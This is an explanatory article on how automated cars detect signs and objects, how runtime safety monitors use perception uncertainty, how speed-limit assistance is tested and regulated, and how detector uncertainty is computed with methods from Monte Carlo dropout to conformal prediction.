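# Perception uncertainty in runtime safety monitors for automated driving

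## How cars detect signs and objects, and what a runtime monitor does

In automated driving, perception turns sensor data into a description of the road, including where other vehicles are, whether someone is about to step off the kerb and what the speed limit is. Neural networks do much of this work, and they make mistakes. Perception uncertainty is an estimate of how likely a network's output is to be wrong. A runtime safety monitor checks the outputs while the vehicle drives. It can use the estimate to reject a doubtful output, widen a safety margin or stop the vehicle.

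The runtime monitor depends on the uncertainty estimate being high when the network is wrong and low when it is right. A highly accurate network can still fail this condition, because its few mistakes may come with estimates as low as those for its correct outputs.

### From the camera image to the car's speed

The camera that films road signs usually sits on the windscreen near the interior mirror, as Menon explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (2026). Each picture goes to a detector, a model that finds objects or signs in sensor data. For every object it finds, the detector outputs a detection, which consists of a box (the rectangle in the image where the object lies), a class (such as "speed limit 50") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often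 detections with that score are right. Ordinary training does not guarantee, for example, that detections with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

A single picture is weak evidence, so a tracker combines detections from several. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres in a second, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second may capture the sign in dozens of them. The tracker predicts where the box from the last picture should lie in the next one, attaches the detection that overlaps the prediction best, and combines the classes. If the detector outputs 50 in most pictures and 60 in two blurred ones, the tracker settles on 50. This removes random errors but does little against a cause that persists from picture to picture, such as mud on the sign, because all the detections share the same mistake.

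Next the software has to work out whether the sign applies to the car. Auto.cz's *Auta chybují ve čtení rychlostních limitů až v čtvrtině případů* reports that early systems picked up stickers on trailers, advertising on billboards and signs for other roads. The software can check the camera's reading against a digital map that stores a limit for each stretch of road. When the two disagree, either may be wrong. The map may lack a temporary sign that a road crew put up last week, or the camera may have read a sign for the exit lane. The designer therefore needs a rule for which one to use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which contains the technical rules for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), names the combination of camera, satellite positioning and digital map as the most reliable option. ISA shows the driver the limit and, when the car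 exceeds it, warns the driver or slows the car.

The car then shows the limit on the dashboard, and some cars also use it to set the cruise control speed. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, gives points for this feature in its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), whether or not the driver has to confirm the new speed. The car should adopt or offer the new speed within five seconds of a change in the limit. If the car doesn't ask for confirmation, a false reading directly causes it to brake or accelerate.

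The car handles pedestrians and other cars through a similar chain. The detector often works on radar or lidar (laser ranging) data as well as images, and its box may be three-dimensional, with a position in metres, a size and a heading. The tracker adds a speed, and a prediction component extends each track a few seconds ahead. The motion planner, which chooses the vehicle's path and speed, then looks for a trajectory that stays clear of the predicted positions. Maps don't list pedestrians, so the system can't check these detections against a map as it can for signs. Position also matters more than it does for signs, because a box one metre too far to the left can put a cyclist outside the lane when she is in it.

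### Counting a detector's mistakes

Testers compare detections with ground truth, a record of what was really there, which people often make by drawing boxes on the images by hand. To decide whether a detected box is close enough to a true one, testers usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the 50 sign is 40 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detected box is the same size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 32 × 40 = 1,280 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,280 = 1,920, so the IoU is 0.67. With a common cut-off of 0.5, the detection counts as correct if the class is also right. For a distant sign only 12 pixels across, the same 8-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.2, and the detection counts as wrong.

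Now suppose the test images contain five real 50 signs, and the detector outputs six detections of that class. Here they are in order of confidence score, with precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the five real signs found so far):

| Confidence score | What was in the box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 sign | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
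| 0.90 | 50 sign | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.85 | sticker on a trailer | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 50 sign | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 50 sign | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 0.30 | billboard | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The fifth sign is not in the table because the detector output nothing for it. It is a missed object, with no box or score for a monitor to reject.

Average precision condenses the table into one number. The simplest version averages the precision at each row where the detector finds another real sign, counting zero for the sign it never finds: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0) / 5 = 0.71. Benchmarks commonly smooth the precision values first, which gives 0.72 here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes. If the detector's average precision for the other class, 30 signs, were 0.89, its mAP over the two classes would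 be 0.80. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU cut-offs.

This number depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so it would still be 0.71 if every score in the table were halved. The table also shows that a monitor can have trouble separating a decent detector's mistakes from its correct detections. If uncertainty is 1 minus the score, the sticker has an uncertainty of 0.15, lower than two of the four correct detections. Any threshold strict enough to reject the sticker also rejects those two real signs, which scored 0.60 and 0.40. A more accurate detector could be worse in this respect if it made a single mistake and gave that mistake a score of 0.99.

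### What a runtime monitor has to work with

On the road there is no ground truth. The monitor has to judge an output from what the vehicle itself has at that moment.

According to the general definition in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), a runtime monitor periodically evaluates a running system and raises an alert when the system behaves undesirably. The monitor therefore needs a specification of undesirable behaviour, and the paper treats writing one for neural-network perception as an open problem. A rule like "stay two metres away from pedestrians" is hard to monitor because it presupposes a reliable list of pedestrians, and the network's list may be wrong.

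*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check the operating conditions. For a car, this means checking that it is still within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed the driving function for. Out-of-distribution monitors reject inputs that differ from the training data, for example a snow-covered sign when all the training images were taken in summer. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for anomalies in the network's internal states or outputs, and a threshold on the detector's uncertainty is one such monitor. The paper's experiment covers runway detection for landing aircraft, but the categories also fit cars fairly well.

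For the 50 sign, a monitor may have the image, the detection with its score, the preceding pictures, the map, data from other sensors, and the car's speed and position. These allow some simple checks. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars on public roads and found that all of them at times displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which do not exist in the UK. Its engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposed that cars filter out readings outside the recognised limits of each market (Awan, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, 2026). Such a filter is a simple runtime monitor that needs no ground truth. It would stop a reading of 100 but not a reading of 60 where the sign shows 40, since both are legal British limits. An uncertainty estimate would have to prove useful on errors of this second kind.

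Researchers use ground truth again when they test the monitor. In the runtime-monitoring experiment of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the scoring penalises the monitor whenever it fails to flag an error by the perception component. By the paper's criteria, a good monitor must also raise safety without lowering availability, because a monitor that rejected every detection would let no error through but would leave the car unable to drive. Two quantities measure this balance. False acceptances are wrong detections that the monitor lets through, and retention is the share of correct detections that it lets through. Uncertainty is usable if some threshold keeps false acceptances below a required limit and still retains enough correct detections for the car to drive.

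### Rejecting an output with and without a driver

How much retention a vehicle needs depends on who is driving. In driver assistance, a person is driving, so the software may withhold an answer. Under the EU regulation, if ISA has no limit to show because a sign is partly hidden, missing or ambiguous, a dedicated signal must make that clear to the driver. If the display shows an assumed limit anyway, a question mark must appear beside the number. The user instructions must explain that the driver remains responsible for observing the real limit. The European Commission describes ISA as leaving the driver in full control of the speed at all times.

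An automated vehicle cannot rely on a driver to supply the speed limit when its monitor rejects a reading. Because the vehicle is already moving and needs a limit immediately, every rejection must trigger a fallback, such as using the lowest plausible limit, switching to a second sensor channel, or making a controlled stop. Each fallback has drawbacks in traffic. For example, a car that slows to 30 km/h on a fast road whenever its monitor rejects a reading creates a new danger. A high rate of needless rejections can therefore make an automated vehicle unfit to drive, although it would only be a nuisance in a dashboard display.

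The EU regulation also separates the two cases, allowing ISA to switch itself off, without notice to the driver, while an automated system such as automated lane keeping controls the speed. The regulation's accuracy requirements therefore do not specify how well an automated vehicle must read signs for its own use. In Britain, the government's draft safety principles for automated vehicles are based on the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and obeying traffic rules is among their themes, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

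### How well cars on sale determine the speed limit

Speed limits are a convenient place to check the perception chain in practice, because EU law requires Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) and independent bodies test it on public roads. The requirement began on 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and on 7 July 2024 for all new vehicles (Council of the European Union, 2021). In *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, the RAC, a British motoring organisation, said that UK law did not require ISA, though it expected manufacturers to leave the system in. Press coverage of the Thatcham test nonetheless describes ISA as mandatory in the UK too.

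For approval, the regulation prescribes a drive of 400 km on public roads. Over the whole drive the car must have the correct limit for 90% of the distance or more. A lower floor of 80% applies separately to each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or dual carriageways. Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must fall in darkness. The measure is a plain ratio,

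TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%,

where d_correct is the distance with the correct limit and d_total the distance that counts. A good deal does not count. Stretches drop out of both figures if the relevant sign is partly hidden, turned the wrong way, missing, or so placed that a driver new to the road would be unsure whether it applies. If the car gets such a stretch right all the same, the manufacturer may ask for it to go back in.

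The regulation tests individual signs separately and in small numbers. The car passes at least three signs that show a numerical limit and at least three that imply one, such as a sign for the end of a restriction. At 20 km/h or more, the car must have the right value available within two seconds of passing each sign. The numbered signs must not be in the car's map data when the test begins, so the car cannot rely on its map instead of its camera. These signs must be undamaged, in clear weather and in view for at least one second.

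An earlier draft required the car to get at least 90% of sign-passing events right, in addition to the 90% requirement for distance, according to a presentation by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). ETSC considered even this too lenient, because the exclusions could leave the real rate far below 90%. The adopted text has no event requirement for the road drive.

Thatcham tested in-car speed limit warnings by driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y over some 4,500 miles of varied roads for more than three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham scored each car by distance and again at every point where the limit changed.

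| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* explains that the test allowed delays of up to two seconds and counted a missed change as an error, just like a wrong number. (Autocar attributes the 90% rule to the parent regulation, 2019/2144, but the rule is in 2021/1958.) All three cars exceed 90% when measured by distance. Al-Ani suggested to Auto Express that the minimum should be 90% of events, which only the BMW would barely meet.

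The two columns differ because a long, easy stretch of road adds many kilometres to the distance measure but only one event to the count of limit changes. For example, a 100 km route might have 82 km of motorway followed by nine 2 km stretches through villages and lanes, each with a new limit. A car that gets the motorway right but shows the wrong limit through three of the short stretches is correct for 94% of the distance but only seven of the ten changes. The real test showed a similar pattern. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes and over 8.7% of the distance, a ratio of about three to one, and for the BMW the ratio was six to one. If each failed change began one stretch with the wrong limit, those stretches were on average a third as long as a typical stretch in the MG and a sixth as long in the BMW. The distance measure therefore understates the failure rate at changes by a larger factor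 for the BMW, the better of the two cars.

The event figure is more useful for designing a monitor, since a monitor accepts or rejects one reading at a time and a wrong reading does most harm where the limit has just dropped. But it doesn't measure a detector's precision or recall, because the dashboard shows the result after tracking and map comparison, and an outdated map can make that result wrong even when the sign was detected correctly. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. Fleet managers in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, most of whom had fitted aftermarket devices, also found accuracy weakest where limits change, at on-ramps and work zones. Both measures also count all errors equally, whatever their size. The BMW was right more often than the Tesla, but its errors were much larger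 than the Tesla's usual 10 mph.

Euro NCAP has begun to score both measures, by distance and by event. Until 2025 its testers drove a 100 km route. They now cover more than 2,000 km in at least three countries, using lidar, radar and cameras on the car to establish the true limits, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Its 2026 protocol counts an event whenever the true limit or the displayed limit changes, so a car that reads a 50 on a trailer as a speed limit loses a point even though there was no road sign. To score, a car must exceed 80% by distance, which is lower than the EU's 90% but applies to all kinds of limits. The protocol gives the event threshold as "> 80 -10%", which presumably means 70%; a draft, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024), had 80% for both. At least 60% of the route in each country is highway, so cars will continue to score better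 by distance than by event.

Early results for speed-limit detection vary widely. On drives through Spain, Italy and France, the BMW X5 determined the limit correctly in 91% of cases and for over 97% of the distance, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The i5 showed a similar gap between the two measures in Britain. The AION UT scored 68%, but Business Motoring's *AION, GEELY, Leapmotor achieve max rating under Euro NCAP regulations* does not specify the measure. American tests are at an earlier stage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) is a draft that uses a straight closed track in daylight and fair weather and has no rating scale yet.

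These figures measure accuracy but not uncertainty. The BMW i5 was wrong at about one speed-limit change in ten, and the Thatcham results don't show whether its software was less certain on those occasions. To find out, a tester would need the internal confidence scores behind each reading as well as the displayed limit. For EU approval, the manufacturer must describe the system's basic design, sensors and map sources, and document its own checks across the member states. The required information does not include confidence scores or how the software uses them. The closest thing to an uncertainty display in the rules is a question mark for signs that are hidden, missing or ambiguous. A car that misreads a clear, well-placed 40 sign as 60 with a confidence score of 0.95 can display 60 without a question mark.

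## How a detector's uncertainty is computed

When a detector reports a 50 speed limit sign, it can be wrong about the sign's existence, class or position. The box may contain a billboard, the sign may show 60, or the box may be half a sign's width too far left. Most uncertainty estimates cover only one or two of these errors, so a low value is of little use in a monitor unless its designer knows which errors the estimate covers.

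*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic uncertainty, which concerns whether an object exists and what class it belongs to, from spatial uncertainty, which concerns the position and size of its bounding box. A standard detector's confidence score expresses only semantic uncertainty. The detector outputs the box as coordinates with no margin of error, and a high score doesn't imply an accurate box, because classifying an object and locating it are distinct tasks.

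### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. An image of a speed limit sign 12 pixels across, seen through rain, may not contain enough detail to tell 50 from 60, and more training would not add it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, as when a sharp image shows a sign design that was absent from the training data. In *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, Meding, Bodin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased die: more throws reveal the bias, but even someone who knows the bias exactly can't predict the next throw.

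Researchers disagree about whether a detector should report aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, prefer aleatoric uncertainty, arguing that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data and models improve and then reveals little about individual detections. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, make epistemic uncertainty a requirement. A runtime monitor needs both, because a detector can misread a sign that is blurred (aleatoric) or unfamiliar (epistemic). No method described below is guaranteed by its design to measure both well.

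### The confidence score and a learned margin

The confidence score requires no extra computation because it is part of the detector's normal output. The network's last layer outputs a number z for each class, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−z) maps it to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 2.2 becomes a score of 0.90, and a z of 4 becomes 0.98. YOLOv8, a widely used camera detector, computes such a score separately for every class. A score of 0.4 for "50" could therefore reflect uncertainty about either the number on the sign or whether there is a sign at all.

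Designers often correct these scores after training by temperature scaling, which divides every z by one constant chosen on held-out images. With a constant of 2, the z of 4 gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98. Scaling can improve calibration by bringing the scores closer to the observed frequencies, but it doesn't change their order. A misread sign that scored higher than a correctly read one still does, so separation stays the same.

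For the box, a network can learn to output a margin along with each coordinate. Kendall and Gal introduced this technique, loss attenuation, in 2017, and Ries and colleagues use it in a current detector. For each box edge the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where y is the true position. Suppose the edge is 8 pixels off. With σ = 2 the loss is 8.7, and with σ = 8 it is only 2.6, so training rewards a wide margin. If the edge is 1 pixel off, the losses are 0.8 and 2.1, and training rewards the narrow one. Over many images, σ comes to reflect the size of error that is typical for small, distant or half-hidden objects. One run of the network yields both values, so the running cost is close to zero. The estimate mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Since σ is itself a learned output, nothing guarantees a sensible value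 for an object unlike any in the training data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, often 10 or 20%, so that the network can't depend on any single unit. In 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on after training and passing the same image through the network several times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

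With a detector, each pass produces its own list of boxes, so the software must also work out which boxes belong together. Miller and colleagues adapted the method to detectors in 2018, and Yang and colleagues still use their clustering procedure. The software sorts all detections from all passes by score. Each detection joins an existing cluster if it has the same class and overlaps the cluster by more than a set IoU, here 0.7; otherwise it starts a new cluster. The software then averages the boxes in each cluster to get the final box and uses the variance of their coordinates as the spatial uncertainty.

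Because detections must have the same class to be clustered together, one traffic sign can produce two detections. If three of five passes read the sign as 50 and two read it as 60, the procedure outputs a detection for each reading. Each has a small cluster, which also occurs when most passes find nothing. A monitor that receives only one of the clusters therefore can't distinguish uncertainty about the sign's class from uncertainty about whether the sign exists.

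The running time grows with the number of passes. Zhang and colleagues needed 525 milliseconds for ten passes of CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time. The method also suits only networks trained with dropout. The averaged box differs from the one the original detector would give, so a manufacturer can't simply reuse its tests of the original. In the traffic-sign experiment of Meding and colleagues, a dropout network classified 97.10% of sign sequences correctly, compared with 97.34% for an ordinary network.

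### Deep ensembles and two indicators for LiDAR boxes

A deep ensemble, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described it in 2017, consists of several complete networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer but can differ where the data leave it open, so their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of four networks needs roughly four times the training, memory and computation of a single network.

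Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained ensembles of four PointPillars networks, which detect cars in LiDAR data. To merge their outputs, the software goes through the boxes of one member in order of confidence. From each other member it adds the box that overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. At least three of the four members must contribute a box, otherwise the ensemble outputs no detection. For each detection Patel and Jung compute two indicators:

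- spatial uncertainty u_s = 1 − the mean IoU over all pairs of contributing boxes
- existence uncertainty u_e = 1 − the mean confidence over all four members, where a member without a box counts as zero

Suppose three members find a car ahead and the fourth finds nothing. All three boxes are 4 metres long and have the same width, height and heading, but they lie at slightly different distances.

| Member | Centre of the box | Confidence |
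|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 m | 0.9 |
| B | 20.4 m | 0.8 |
| C | 20.8 m | 0.7 |
| D | no box | counts as 0 |

The boxes of A and B share 3.6 metres of length and together cover 4.4, so their IoU is 0.82. The same holds for B and C. A and C share 3.2 metres out of 4.8, which gives 0.67. The indicators are therefore

u_s = 1 − (0.82 + 0.82 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.23

u_e = 1 − (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.40

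Member D affects only the existence indicator. If the formula left D out, u_e would be 0.20, half as large. Even if A, B and C all had a confidence of 1, u_e would still be 0.25 because D missed the car. A threshold below 0.25 therefore rejects every detection that one member missed, however confident the others are. If C had also missed the car, only two members would have detected it, the ensemble would have output no detection, and the car would have been a missed object.

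The two indicators also behave differently when the members agree. If four members each give the same box a confidence of 0.5, u_s is 0 and u_e is 0.5, so the existence indicator measures low confidence rather than disagreement. If all four instead place the same car box on a hedge with a confidence of 0.95, u_s is 0 and u_e is 0.05, and the monitor accepts a car that isn't there. This can happen because the members share an architecture and training data, so they can learn the same mistake even though they start from different weights.

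### Ensembles that fit in a car

A car has to process each image within a fraction of a second on limited hardware, so several groups have looked for ways to get an ensemble's output without running every member on every image. In 2023, Meding and colleagues proposed Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time (DESOT) for traffic signs. DESOT runs one member on each image of a sign, taking the members in turn. With five members, the first image goes to member 1, the second to member 2, and the sixth to member 1 again. Each member outputs a probability for every sign class, and the software averages these over the sequence. The uncertainty is the entropy of this average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

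Processing each image takes as much computation as running a single network, but it takes more memory because the car must store all five members and probably keep at least two loaded at a time. In the experiment, each sequence had 11 images taken at 15 per second, covering a little under a second of driving.

| Method | Networks run per image | Sequences classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One network, one image only | 1 | 94.85% |
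| One network, average of 11 images | 1 | 97.34% |
| DESOT, five members | 1 | 97.60% |
| Full ensemble, five members | 5 | 97.64% |

DESOT nearly matches the full ensemble, but most of the gain comes from using 11 images instead of one. The other members add only about a quarter of a percentage point. In all the methods, averaging over a sequence also made the probabilities fit the observed frequencies less well than for single images. Meding and colleagues had set the temperature on single images, and averaging then lowered the confidence further. The experiment covers only the classification of signs. Human annotators had marked the signs and a tracker had followed them, so the networks never had to decide whether a sign was there.

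Yang and colleagues' GroupEnsemble gets several sets of detections from one network. It builds on DETR, a family of detectors in which an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder turns the features into detections. The decoder starts from a few hundred learned vectors called object queries, each of which yields one possible detection. Group DETR, a training method from 2023, speeds up learning by training several groups of queries in parallel, then discards all but one group. GroupEnsemble keeps five groups and uses a mask to stop them from exchanging information, so each group produces a complete list of detections. The software then clusters the detections from all the lists, as it does with dropout.

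GroupEnsemble computes a cluster's final score by multiplying its highest confidence by the share of groups that found the object. If three of five groups find a pedestrian and the highest confidence is 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. Patel and Jung would average all the scores instead. In their four-member example, GroupEnsemble's rule would give 0.9 × 3/4 ≈ 0.68, while theirs gives 0.60. Both rules lower the score when a member misses the object, but a threshold chosen for one would be wrong for the other.

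Yang and colleagues measured the cost on a workstation graphics card. The times below are for the decoder only.

| Method | Decoder time per image | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Dropout, five passes in parallel | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| GroupEnsemble, five groups | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |
| Five separate decoders, run in turn | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |

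Running the dropout passes in parallel removes most of the delay dropout is known for, at least in this kind of detector. The last row understates the resources a true deep ensemble needs, because its five decoders share one encoder. Five complete networks would have about 216 million parameters. Sharing an encoder also limits what the less demanding variants can detect. If the encoder turns a shadow into features that resemble a pedestrian, all five groups start from the same false features and may well agree.

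### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence in place of a bare probability. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the approach for classification in 2018, and Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, have applied it to both the classes and the boxes of YOLOv8. For each class the network outputs two non-negative numbers, the evidence e⁺ that the class is present and the evidence e⁻ that it is absent. From these the software computes

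probability = (e⁺ + 1) / (e⁺ + e⁻ + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (e⁺ + e⁻ + 2)

A detection with e⁺ = 8 and e⁻ = 0 and another with e⁺ = 80 and e⁻ = 8 both have a probability of 0.9, so an ordinary confidence score could not distinguish them. Their uncertainties, however, are 0.20 and 0.02. The low evidence for the first detection suggests that the network has little basis for its prediction, while the second has plenty of evidence, some of it conflicting.

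Ev-YOLO computes the uncertainty of a box in a similar way. YOLOv8 represents the distance from a reference point to each edge of the box as a distribution over 16 bins, and Ev-YOLO collects evidence for every bin. The uncertainty of an edge is 16 divided by the sum of the total evidence and 16. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimated position is in the middle of the range. The uncertainty falls to 0.1 when the total evidence is 144.

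The network needs one pass per image, like an ordinary detector, but designers have to retrain it with a different loss, which includes a penalty that reduces evidence for wrong answers. For the boxes, Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues had to cap this penalty at a tenth of its usual weight because training collapsed otherwise. Accuracy also fell somewhat, with an mAP of 86.3% on KITTI, a German driving dataset, against 91.0% for the standard version.

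The "evidence" values are outputs of the last layer, like the confidence score. They are not counts of similar training images, as the word might suggest. Whether they drop for an unfamiliar object has to be tested.

### The Laplace approximation

Carmakers may be unwilling to retrain a detector that has already passed its safety tests. The Laplace approximation, which MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, estimates the uncertainty in a trained network's weights (the millions of numbers that training adjusts) without changing the network. The less the training loss rises when a weight is changed slightly, the more uncertain that weight is, because many other values would have fitted the data about as well.

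Offline, the software measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights and inverts the result to get a covariance matrix Σ of plausible weight changes. Online, it computes a matrix J for each new image, which contains the sensitivity of every output to each weight. The covariance of the outputs is then J Σ Jᵀ. For example, if a single weight has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the position of a box moves by 15 metres per unit of weight, the position has a standard deviation of 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 metres.

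Computing the sensitivities makes the method slow. Zhang and colleagues describe each LiDAR box by nine numbers (position, size, heading and velocity), and each number requires its own backward pass through the network. With 97 boxes per frame on average, that makes about 875 passes, and they measured 10.6 seconds per frame. Their alternative, MC-GLM, draws ten random weight changes from Σ, applies a scaled-down version of each, and records how all the boxes move. This takes 11 passes however many boxes there are and cuts the time to 542 milliseconds, about the same as for dropout. The detector's original boxes stay unchanged. Storing the curvature takes an extra 173 megabytes of memory for the last layers alone or 651 for the whole network, compared with 35 for the network itself.

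MC-GLM is supposed to approximate the slow calculation, but it assigned above-average uncertainty to 40% of the inaccurate boxes, compared with 10 to 14% for the slow method. MC-GLM's share also depended heavily on the size of the miniature change, as it was 1% with a change of 10⁻³ and reached 40% only with 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more exact approximation. That would explain a result close to the slow method's, but not one three or four times as high. If the network uses ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding errors may contribute to the estimate, because 10⁻⁷ is near the relative precision of those numbers.

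### Changing the object and looking again

Another way to test a detection without retraining is to alter the object slightly and see whether the detector still finds it. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) shifts the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object, leaves the rest of the image unchanged, and runs the detector again. Over several runs, the variance of the confidence score indicates semantic uncertainty, and the variance of the box coordinates indicates spatial uncertainty. For example, confidence scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79 have a variance of about 0.0001, while scores of 0.62, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.35 have a variance of 0.027, which indicates greater semantic uncertainty.

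A weighted sum combines the two parts, with 0.75 for the score and 0.25 for the box. But in the reported averages, the coordinate variances are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the score variances. Unless the software rescales the variances first, the sum contains almost no information about position.

The method assumes that colour should not matter to a correct detection. That is reasonable for cars and traffic cones, which were among the classes in the experiment. It is less so for traffic signs, because a red ring and a blue disc mean different things and a strong change of hue could cause a sign to be misread. The reruns also take time. With the largest version of YOLOv8, the system processed five images per second on a data-centre graphics card, so a car at 100 km/h would travel five to six metres between results.

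### Conformal prediction

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee. A spatial uncertainty of 0.23 doesn't specify how many centimetres the motion planner should add around a car. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s on, uses errors on held-out data to calculate such a margin. It works with any detector and adds almost no computation at runtime.

In an example with 99 held-out objects, the software records how far the detector misplaced the left edge of each box. For a margin that should fail at most 10% of the time (α = 0.1), it uses the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 pixels, the software reports every left edge as its detected position plus or minus 6 pixels. The interval for a new object then contains the true edge with a probability of at least 90%.

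If the new object is of the same kind as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This result doesn't depend on how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

If each of a box's four edges has a 10% chance of lying outside its interval, up to 40% of boxes may have at least one such edge, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. Ries and colleagues used this setting on three driving datasets and found that between 69 and 75% of the enlarged boxes contained the true one. These figures exceed 60% because errors in the edges of a box tend to occur together. To guarantee 90% for whole boxes, the designer has to limit each edge's chance of lying outside its interval to 2.5%. In the example, this means using the 98th of the 99 errors, which gives a much wider margin.

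A fixed margin is too wide for easy objects and too narrow for hard ones. Ries and colleagues therefore divide each held-out error by the learned σ before sorting, and multiply by σ again when they apply the margin. If the resulting factor is 2.5, a clearly visible car with σ = 1 pixel gets a margin of 2.5 pixels, and a half-hidden one with σ = 6 pixels gets 15 pixels. On KITTI, this raised the average overlap between enlarged and true boxes from 75% to 80%, but the share of true boxes fully contained fell from 75% to 72%.

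The guarantee from conformal prediction is of limited use to a monitor that has to reject wrong detections. A fixed margin can't rank boxes by uncertainty because it is the same for every box, and a scaled margin ranks them exactly as σ did. If σ is low for a badly misplaced box, the scaled margin will also be narrow, and the guarantee will still hold as long as such boxes are rare enough.

The same idea extends to class and existence. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out images to set three values: a confidence threshold that decides which boxes to keep, a margin for position, and a cut-off for classes. The class output becomes a set, such as "50 or 60", which should contain the true class with a chosen probability. For the confidence threshold, one option counts an image as a failure if it has fewer detections than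 real objects. This rule does not depend on where the detections are, so an image with one missed pedestrian and one false detection elsewhere would pass.

The guarantee is also an average over all objects or images. If 80% of objects are near and their margins hold 97.5% of the time, the overall rate can be exactly the guaranteed 90% even though margins for the remaining 20%, which are distant, hold only 60% of the time. Designers can set separate margins for each group if they have enough data for each, as Ries and colleagues did for object classes.

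Above all, the held-out data and the new data must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. If engineers set a margin using data from dry summer roads, it is not guaranteed to hold in winter rain. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it under different conditions on another, CODA, but they set the margins on a random part of CODA and applied them to the rest. Their result shows that margins can still work for a detector on unfamiliar roads, provided that engineers first collect labelled data from those roads.

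## Uncertainty estimated outside the model for traffic-sign recognition

A network that reads speed limit signs can give the same confidence score in sunshine and in heavy rain, although it makes more mistakes in rain. Engineers can measure how often the network misreads signs in each kind of weather, and the car's software then uses the error rate for the current weather as the uncertainty. This method groups errors by driving conditions and gives a probability that the output is wrong, whereas conformal prediction turns errors in held-out data into a margin or a set of classes.

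The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) developed this idea into the uncertainty wrapper. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the wrapper with traffic-sign recognition as its example. The wrapper treats the network as a black box, using its outputs and some information about the situation but not its weights. A carmaker could therefore add one to a sign reader bought from a supplier without retraining the network.

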